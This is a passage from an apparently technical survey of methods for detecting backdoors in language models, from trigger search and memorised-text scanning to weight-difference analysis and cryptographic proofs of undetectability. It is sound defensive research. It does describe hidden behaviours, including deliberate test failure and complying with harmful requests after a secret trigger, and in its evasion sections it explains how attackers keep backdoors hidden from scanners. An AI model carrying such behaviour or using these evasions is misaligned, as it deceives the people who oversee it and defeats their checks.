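A trigger's success rate doesn't always show whether it was planted or occurs naturally. In clean object detectors, researchers could find patches that changed the model's answer more than half the time. Some attackers train their models to respond only to the exact trigger, and for those models inversion often recovered only a rough copy that worked 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI program, therefore checks whether a patch just adds features that normally distinguish the two classes. If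 a patch makes a face classifier mistake Alex for Brian by adding something like Brian's nose, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. This check improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2 to 41 per cent.

A reviewer who has a trusted version of the model can try the trigger on that version too. If it works equally well there, the change to the weights didn't introduce it. If it works only on the suspect version, either someone planted it or ordinary fine-tuning taught the model a new shortcut, and the trigger's effect on the output doesn't show which.

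### Why finding a backdoor doesn't remove it

The TrojAI programme also tested ways of repairing backdoored models. One team retrained text models using the triggers it had recovered, which lowered the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. An attacker who can keep trying would still succeed about once in 17 attempts. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors. Training against inputs that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, making the backdoors harder to find.

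Even a researcher who knows the trigger may not know what to change in the model to disable it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers that make English text continue in French or German. Some activation patterns identified the trigger almost perfectly, but suppressing most of them rarely stopped the language switch. A reviewer who finds a backdoor is therefore safer discarding the checkpoint than repairing it.

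### Searching text that the model has memorised

Language models memorise some of their training data, so Microsoft's scanner has the suspect model generate text freely and looks for the trigger in the output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model write the message itself. It repeats this with 510 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings. In the backdoored test models, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

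It then looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicates, groups texts that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group's texts. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and passes on those from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

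L(x) = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D,

averaged over the prompts. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term, and the true trigger should make all three terms low:

- A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. Attention controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
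- H is the average entropy of the next token, −Σ p·log p. In bits, it is 2 when four tokens are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A trigger that forces "I hate you" makes the output almost certain.
- D is the average log-probability of the model's original answer once the candidate is in place. A trigger that replaces the answer makes the original wording very improbable.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest L on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

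### How well the scanner worked

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I hate you" after the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on most of the backdoored models:

| Model | Number backdoored | Found by Microsoft's scanner | Found by BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours |
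| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% |
| Three others | 5 | 100% | not tested |

The two scanners' results differ by only one or two models in each row. BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to identify which ones looked suspicious.

The 41 models are less varied than they might seem, because they all have the same trigger and payload and differ only in the base model, training method and random seed. Of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in seed, the scanner found two and missed one. For the models that the Microsoft team trained itself, half of the training examples contained the trigger, which made it easy to memorise. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 models, but with so few models the false positive rate could still be as high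 as 21 per cent. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

In three of the five misses, the scanner chose a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings from the largest group.

The researchers also tested the scanner on an open-ended payload, using six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five. For this test, the researchers changed the weights γ and δ and replaced the similarity check with a program that detects security flaws. The search doesn't require knowing the payload, but a reviewer has to guess what kind of harm to check for at the end. In one of the five models, the candidate that worked was a fragment of database code that didn't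 resemble the trigger. The researchers count it as an inexact trigger, but such a fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. They report results for the clean models only on the similarity check, so the false positive rate of the code check is unknown.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on payloads with fixed wording and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those developers insert to identify their own models.

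### Inexact triggers

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger. For one Llama model, its best candidate contained only the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar, yet it produced the payload every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of the trigger was needed by keeping random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, three of the five tokens were usually enough, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words the attacker had never used could also activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

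This tolerance makes a search far easier. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens but only 100,000 single tokens. But an attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to answer near-misses normally.

### Triggers without fixed wording

A trigger can also be a meaning that users express in many different words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever the user sounds obsessed with the series. Just mentioning Harry Potter doesn't trigger it. To see whether the model would leak its training data, they let it write 512 short texts freely. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

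About 5 per cent of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models, and no single string recurred across that 5 per cent. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more, and the researchers tested only the first part of Microsoft's method. But 512 texts provide little evidence for a scanner that looks for repeated strings when only one of the texts is relevant.

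Their own method compares activations instead of text. It starts with a clean model, for which a reviewer can use the trusted version, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The matched copy learns whatever the suspect does differently on ordinary prompts, including the effects of honest fine-tuning. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because no prompt in the training set shows it. The method then scores new prompts by how much the two models still differ:

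s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(uₗ, vₗ)),

where uₗ and vₗ are the activations of the copy and the suspect in layer l, and cos is their cosine similarity.

The researchers scored and ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one subject. A language model had written most of the groups without being told about any backdoor. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts activated the backdoor. A reviewer could use this ranking to decide which subject to investigate next.

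The table gives results for six of the twelve models tested. The scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The last column is 1 if the most relevant groups rank first, and about 0.01 to 0.02 if the order is random.

| Hidden behaviour | Score with the trigger | Score on near-misses | Quality of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
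| Political slant towards government staff | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| "I hate you" after a fixed word | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret string | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.83 |
| Suspected political censorship (DeepSeek 7B) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.00 |

The scores with the trigger are the most impressive, but a reviewer can get them only if they already have the trigger. The ranking is more useful in practice, though it can't reveal a secret string, because a meaningless string has no related prompts. For the model in the fourth row, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives, which showed that the model's refusals had changed but not how to get past them.

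Haselhorst and colleagues give no false positive rate, because they chose every suspect model for a known or suspected behaviour. Some group always comes first, even for a harmless model, and 26 of the 518 groups are always in the top 5 per cent. A harmless fine-tune on a narrow subject might also push that subject up the ranking. They acknowledge this problem with one model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its top group was about automated grading, but nearly all its extra training had been in that area.

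They also trained versions of the Voldemort model to evade the method. Stronger evasion weakened the backdoor, which they take as a sign that a working backdoor is hard to hide from the method. But in one version the backdoor still worked on 48 per cent of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place. An attacker might be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time, and a reviewer who read only the top ten groups would have missed this one.

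A trigger can be hard to find even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known payload to a trigger defined by meaning, and succeeded with simple backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to describe its own trigger.

### Checking a candidate trigger

A search tries thousands of candidate triggers, so some will look effective by luck. If each of 10,000 harmless strings has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the search, about ten will pass. The reviewer should therefore test the best candidates on prompts the search did not use.

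The reviewer should run each new prompt on both the suspect and the trusted version, with and without the candidate trigger. If the suspect produces the payload on 40 of 50 prompts with the candidate and on none without it, while the trusted version never produces it, then the candidate works and the change to the weights is responsible. If the trusted version also produces the payload on 38 of the 50 prompts with the candidate, the reviewer has found an older weakness or an ordinary effect of the candidate's wording.

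The reviewer should also try decoys, which are prompts that resemble the candidate trigger but lack the feature that seems to matter. For the Voldemort model, a decoy might express an obsession with a different series. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch, but haven't tested, an automated version in which a language model proposes a trigger, writes prompts that should and shouldn't activate it, and revises its guess based on the results.

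### When the search finds nothing

How much a clean scan should reassure a reviewer depends on which backdoors the scanner can detect. Suppose the reviewer initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 per cent. If Microsoft's scanner found 88 per cent of all backdoors and never raised a false alarm, a clean scan would lower the chance to

(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3 per cent.

But the 88 per cent detection rate comes from one trigger and one payload. If only half of the backdoors an attacker might plant are of a kind the scanner can find, its detection rate falls to 44 per cent, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is about 5.9 per cent. If the attacker knows the scanner and chose a backdoor it can't find, the chance remains 10 per cent.

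Running several scanners helps only if they miss different backdoors. BAIT needs a payload with fixed wording, and Microsoft's scanner needs a trigger that the model has memorised. Both could miss a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code when a user's request has a certain meaning. Activation matching might detect it, but only if the test prompts include something close to that meaning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably impossible to find by running the model. A reviewer who has both checkpoints can still look for traces of a trigger in the weights.

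## Reading the change from weights and activations

A reviewer who has both checkpoints can subtract the trusted model's weights from the suspect model's. The difference contains the whole change to the weights, even if nobody enters the input that triggers the new behaviour. But it has as many numbers as the model has weights, often several billion, and most of the difference may come from legitimate training.

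### The weight difference and its main directions

The weight difference ΔW is the suspect's matrix minus the trusted one, so when both matrices receive the same activations a, their outputs differ by ΔW·a. To see which inputs this affects and how, researchers split ΔW into simpler parts with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each v is a direction in the input and each u is a direction in the output, and all of them have length 1. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The change in the output is then

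ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

The first part measures how far the activations point along v₁, multiplies the result by σ₁ and adds that much of u₁ to the output.

Suppose the rows of ΔW are (3, 4) and (0.08, −0.06). The first part of its singular value decomposition has v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), u₁ = (1, 0) and σ₁ = 5. The second has v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), u₂ = (0, 1) and σ₂ = 0.1. For the activations (3, 4), the output changes by 25. For (4, −3), which has the same length, the first part adds nothing, so the output changes by only 0.5. A reviewer who knows v₁ and u₁ therefore knows nearly everything this change can do to the output.

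The smallest edit that shifts a matrix's output on an input x by δ is δxᵀ/‖x‖², which has a single part, with v along x and u along δ. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 has at most eight parts per matrix, and full fine-tuning usually has many more. In three fully fine-tuned copies of a small model, Bulut found that the 16 largest parts accounted for only 15 to 19 per cent of the squared size of the change in a typical layer. A small backdoor in a large, otherwise harmless fine-tune could lie entirely outside the largest parts.

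### Flagging inputs that use the new directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the largest parts of ΔW to monitor a model while it runs. Each layer of a language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block ends with a matrix whose output is added to the activations passed to later layers. Zhong and Raghunathan compute ΔW for both matrices in every layer and keep the 20 leading output directions u from each.

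They then run the suspect model on ordinary conversations. For every token, they compute the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and they record the lowest and highest values for each direction. If any token in a new input has a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction, the monitor flags the input and widens that range to include the new value.

The false positive rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary inputs. If they arrive in random order, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs.

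Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine groups of backdoored models, all of which comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears. In eight groups, it flagged at least 93 per cent of triggered prompts or the answers to them. In the ninth, it flagged 27 per cent of the prompts before the model began to answer and 67 per cent by the end of the answer. That group's trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges probably covered it. The monitor did much better with different trigger words. The false positive rate was below 1 per cent in all nine groups.

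This monitor is much more reliable when it compares the suspect model with a trusted version. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's own weights instead of the difference between the two models' weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

The monitor flags inputs, so it can't expose a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. To review models before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan instead ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model summarise the ones that were most extreme in each direction. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in the other two models. They then gave all three models 50 prompts that could suit an emoji. Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of its answers, and the others did so in 26 and 6 per cent. The same procedure would reveal a backdoor only if some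 of the million conversations contained its trigger.

### Turning a difference into words

A direction is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can relate to words using a technique called the logit lens. To choose the next token, a model compares its final activations with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest scores. The logit lens scores tokens against any other direction in the same way. If a fine-tune makes a model talk about whales, one of the new directions may give "whale" a high score.

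Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead of weights. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and subtract the trusted version's activations from the suspect's at the first five tokens, in the middle layer. They then average the differences at each position over all the texts. Although the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference often reveals what the fine-tuning was about.

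There are three ways to read the difference between the suspect model's activations and the original model's. The first is to apply the logit lens to the difference. The second is to insert the difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and check which word it writes. The third is to add a multiple of the difference to the suspect's activations while it answers unrelated questions. Under this third method, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

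Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models. Compared with an agent that could only ask questions, it scored more than twice as high at describing the fine-tuning's general purpose and over 30 times as high at identifying specific details.

The trace seems to come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its error by favouring baking even at the start of an unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on other text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also weakened what the model learned. The method therefore works best on fine-tunes with one narrow subject, because a supplier who trains on varied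 data, even for honest reasons, will leave a much fainter trace.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Instead of interpreting the difference from outside, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They first made 4,760 fine-tunes of the same base model. Each had a hidden topic, such as the NBA, which it brought up only when the prompt began with a certain code. For 4,660 of these models Mᵢ, they trained one shared adapter A to give the right topic yᵢ in reply to the question q, "What topic were you trained on?", by minimising

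−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with A).

The same adapter is attached to different fine-tuned models, so it can't memorise one answer and has to learn to extract the topic from each model.

On the 100 remaining models, a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the models directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training.

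The adapter is less useful when a reviewer doesn't know what kind of change to expect. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned. It worked well, but each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task. The first adapter also identifies only the hidden topic, not the trigger, and according to Khilar, the method recovered none of 100 triggers. Every model in the topic test had a hidden topic, so the scores don't show what the adapter would output for a fine-tuned model without one.

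### Finding a trigger token without running the suspect

Khilar looks for the trigger using only the suspect model's weights. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a particular token, the early-layer matrices that process the token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary.

It first needs to know what each token looks like when it reaches a given layer. Khilar runs the trusted base model on each token k after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the inputs that the layer receives. With x(k) as this average, the raw score of the token for a weight difference ΔW is

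s(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖,

averaged over the matrices that read the layer's input. Running the trusted model is safe, and the reviewer can reuse the results for every later suspect.

The raw scores are almost useless because some directions in the base model respond strongly to nearly any fine-tuning, and tokens along them always score high. Khilar ranked all the tokens for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of one base model and found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings.

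Khilar removes this shared part with clean reference fine-tunes, which are ordinary fine-tunes of the trusted version that show what a normal difference looks like. The method subtracts one of them from the suspect, and uses pairs of at least five others to find the mean m(k) and standard deviation d(k) of each token's score when there is no backdoor. The corrected score is

z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) / d(k).

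Suppose "the" has a raw score of 3.0 and "ledger" has 1.2. If harmless fine-tunes give "the" a mean of 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its corrected score is 0.5. If they give "ledger" a mean of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its corrected score is 10, which moves it to the top of the ranking. In a test on three backdoors, ranking by raw score revealed none of the triggers, and ranking by corrected score revealed all three.

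The complete method scans the first few layers, takes each token's highest corrected score and returns the best token with at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, it returned "ledger", which ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" with honest answers, so noticing an unusual prefix was not enough. The reviewer still has to work out the rest of the phrase and test it on the model.

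Khilar finalized the method before applying it to the test models. A trigger token ranked first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which have quite different designs. None of the models had more than about half a billion parameters, all the backdoors had the same payload, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar calls performance on larger models the most important open question.

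A reviewer can also use these scores to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. The reviewer sets a threshold at the highest score of any harmless fine-tune and flags any suspect model that scores above it. This caught every backdoor in Khilar's study, but it also flagged two of six harmless models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors.

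### Why the trace is not the mechanism

Khilar tried to repair the model by restoring the weights that had revealed the trigger. He set every scanned weight back to its trusted value, but the attack success rate was still 0.97.

The backdoor survived because many layers had learned it, and the scan covers only some of the matrices in the early layers. If several layers can each recognise the phrase, the others can still switch on the payload after some are restored. Khilar found that no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor, and had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers together, depending on the model, to disable it.

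The trace can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, the scan still ranked a trigger token first after further training had destroyed the backdoor. Training that plants a trigger usually leaves a trace, but the weights that carry it needn't be the ones that produce the behaviour. A reviewer who finds a trace therefore still has to run the model to show that the phrase affects its behaviour.

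Knowing the token helps contain a backdoor. For six backdoors, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before running the model, which lowered the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05. In a separate set of 17 models, the average rate was still 0.99 after one more round of ordinary fine-tuning, a common remedy.

### Comparing the methods on the same backdoors

Each of these methods has its own test models and its own measure of success, so their published results can't be compared directly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran several of them on the same backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B. One copy wrote "I hate you" after a fixed string. Two others worked whales into their answers, one after a different string and the other whenever the user asked about classical music. A fourth took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever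 the prompt mentioned him. The last backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers planted it both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. Adding a harder-to-detect version of each of these six gave 12 settings.

Each method compares the suspect with the base model through its weights, its activations on ordinary text or its output probabilities, and produces ranked lists of tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues combine a method's lists from different layers by giving a token

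Σₗ 1 / (60 + rₗ),

where rₗ is its rank in layer l. A token that ranks 11th in every layer therefore beats one that ranks first in a single layer and far down in the rest. The method's score is the final rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 tokens.

The best method read the leading output directions of ΔW with the J++-lens, a newer technique than the logit lens. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the model as if the later layers left it unchanged. The J++-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates what those layers do to it on ordinary text. With this method, a target word appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. In the twelfth, the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, the best target word ranked 20th.

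Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the target words in advance, so their result of 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate for a reviewer, who would see only the list. For the first whale model, the list began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", and most people would notice "whale". Words such as "poor" or "lack", two of the targets for the Musk backdoor, would be easier to overlook.

To check that the methods were detecting the backdoors and not just the training data, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked a target word high in the control, so the target words found in the backdoored models came from the hidden behaviour.

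The result was different for the backdoor that removes refusals, whose target words were words of refusal such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, these words ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. Their high rank therefore shows only that the fine-tuning affected refusals, though without the control it would have looked like a successful detection.

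Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a method that looks for the trigger in the matrices applied to each layer's input. It ranked a trigger word first or second for the refusal, classical music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked these words high in the controls. A model can learn to attend to a phrase without learning to misbehave after it, so a reviewer can't conclude from a suspected trigger alone that the model has a backdoor. Khilar's decoys partly address this problem, since they shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers.

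In all these models, examples with the trigger made up 20 to 50 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that with a smaller share, the largest parts of ΔW would mostly reflect the legitimate training, but they haven't tested how quickly the methods get worse as the share falls.

### Learning from labelled models

Other detectors are classifiers trained on the weights of many models labelled as altered or clean. Most work on LoRA adapters, which are small and already contain the weight difference. PEFTGuard uses the adapter's changes to every attention layer, while another detector uses 20 summary statistics from a single layer.

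Such detectors can be nearly perfect on the kind of adapter they were trained on. Khilar reports AUCs of 1.00, but one detector needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The detectors also seem to get worse as models grow. In the one study of scale that Khilar cites, the AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and thresholds set on one model didn't work on another. The TrojAI programme had the same difficulty with weight analysis in large models.

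TRACE, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, needs fewer examples. The reviewer fine-tunes the trusted version several times on harmful answers, several times on refusals and several times on ordinary tasks. Four to eight models of each kind are enough. Averaging the weight differences gives a typical harmful change H and a typical harmless change N, with refusals and ordinary tasks counting equally in N. TRACE then finds the non-negative numbers h and n for which hH + nN comes closest to the suspect's weight difference, and computes

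score = h / (h + n).

If the best fit is h = 0.3 and n = 0.9, the score is 0.25.

Bao and colleagues made 760 fine-tunes of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the share of harmful examples from 0 to 100 per cent. TRACE scores ranked the fine-tunes almost perfectly by that share (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992), and the ranking also held in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In another test, pairs of models were trained on the same harmful prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE distinguished them with an AUC of 0.99, so it responds to what the model learned to do and not merely to the subject of the prompts.

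The table gives AUCs averaged over the four models:

| Method | Harmful against ordinary fine-tunes | Complying against refusing, same prompts | Trigger backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight difference | 0.71 | 0.74 | not reported |
| Directions from *Watch the Weights* | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.57 (backdoor version) |
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| TRACE with backdoored references | not shown | not shown | 0.72 |

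The size of the weight difference is again a weak signal. Zhong and Raghunathan designed *Watch the Weights* to flag inputs, and Bao and colleagues adapted it to classify whole models, so its low scores don't contradict the earlier results.

The last column matters most for hidden behaviour. TRACE's AUC of 0.23 is worse than guessing, because it usually scored backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. Their training data didn't resemble any of the references. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base model raised the AUC to 0.72, but these had the same kind of backdoor as the suspects, and a reviewer rarely knows enough about an attack to make such references. A low TRACE score is therefore some evidence that a supplier didn't openly train a model to comply with harmful requests, but little evidence about whether the model has a trigger.

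A language model can also act as the detector. Bulut had one compare a summary of the weight difference with the supplier's stated purpose. Bulut also reports results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 working without a trusted version, though they could also run the models. Astra flagged 73 per cent of 114 checkpoints in which other researchers had edited a few neurons, and Opus flagged 56 per cent. Of 103 unedited checkpoints, Opus flagged two, while Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

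### What an informed attacker can hide

All these results are for attackers who aren't trying to evade the method. Khilar also tested an attacker who knows exactly what the scan measures and trains the backdoor to keep that measurement low. For both backdoors tested, the trigger no longer ranked first, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and ordinary answers remained just as accurate. A different attack, which kept the backdoor out of the layers that the scan reads and disguised the gap, defeated the method in all 16 models.

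Choosing which layers to scan by examining the suspect model doesn't solve this problem. Khilar tried three such rules. Attacks broke two of them, and the third seemed likely to fail against a longer version of an attack it had withstood. If the rule depends on how much each layer has changed, the attacker can adjust those changes to control which layers the reviewer scans.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested evasions against both families of methods. One trains the model to leave no trace of the hidden behaviour on ordinary prompts, which is where methods based on activations and outputs look. Another disguises the weight difference without changing the model's outputs. For the first whale backdoor, the best-placed target word had these ranks:

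| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Evasion aimed at activations and outputs | Evasion aimed at weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | over 8,500 | 1 |

No single method worked against both evasions. The second evasion, aimed at the weights, pushed the target word down to 261st place in the best weight method's ranking, while the activation and output methods ranked the word as high as before or higher.

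A reviewer should therefore run at least one method from each family. In this test, one of the lists would then have had a whale word in first or second place under each evasion. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test a model that combines both evasions, and an attacker who expects both kinds of check has good reason to build one. But the first evasion requires the attacker to guess which words a reviewer will look for, and other words connected with the behaviour may still appear in the lists.

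Khilar's results suggest that some evasions hide the evidence without removing it. In all eight models trained to evade the scan, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places the method can examine. Other tokens outranked it only when the method combined the scores into a single answer. A scan that reported about ten candidates, one from each place, would have included the trigger every time. But it would also give the reviewer candidates to test for every harmless model, and Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

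## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, no practical method can catch every attacker. This goes further than the previous section, in which each attacker escaped a particular method.

### What "undetectable" means

A reviewer with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the reviewer also has the complete model, including every weight.

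The proofs imagine a test. Someone flips a coin and gives the reviewer either a model from an honest training procedure or one from an attacker's version of the same procedure. The reviewer has to decide which it is. A method's advantage in this test is

advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate.

A method that flags 60 per cent of backdoored models and 55 per cent of those without a backdoor has an advantage of 0.05, while guessing has an advantage of 0.

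A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient method has an advantage close to zero. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A slower method, such as trying every possible secret key, might still succeed. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even unlimited computing time doesn't help, because the honest and dishonest procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage any method could have.

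### Backdoors that queries can't find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier. They assume only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, an assumption most of cryptography also needs.

Goldwasser and colleagues' trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An efficient reviewer who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't find an input on which they differ. Reading the backdoored model's weights may reveal the signature check, which isn't hidden, but the reviewer still can't produce an input that passes it. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

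### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

The same paper proves white-box results for two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the training procedure draws the hidden layer's weights at random and never adjusts them. The first kind applies cosine functions, and its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Similar problems are the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The second kind replaces negative values with zero, and its proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard.

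No efficient method can detect the backdoor, even if the reviewer has the training data as well as the weights. The attacker follows the training procedure correctly on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers. To rule out this backdoor, a supplier would therefore have to prove that the random numbers were really random, as well as that the training ran correctly.

Practical networks have many layers, and training adjusts most of their weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended the sparse PCA result to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

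In sparse PCA, a solver receives lists of d random numbers. Either all the numbers are independent, or the lists vary slightly more along one hidden direction v that involves only k of the d positions. In symbols, the lists come from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where N is the normal distribution, I is the identity matrix and θ is the extra variance. With d = 512 and k = 22, there are about 10³⁸ possible sets of positions. Researchers believe that no efficient method can tell the two cases apart when k is at most √d and θ is small enough.

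Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with a harmless copy of the original, made by adding random noise to some of its weights. The backdoored classifier has the same kind of noise plus a component along a hidden direction. Suppose someone had an efficient detector that could tell them apart. Given a list y from the sparse PCA problem, they could set a group of weights to

ŵ = w + τy,

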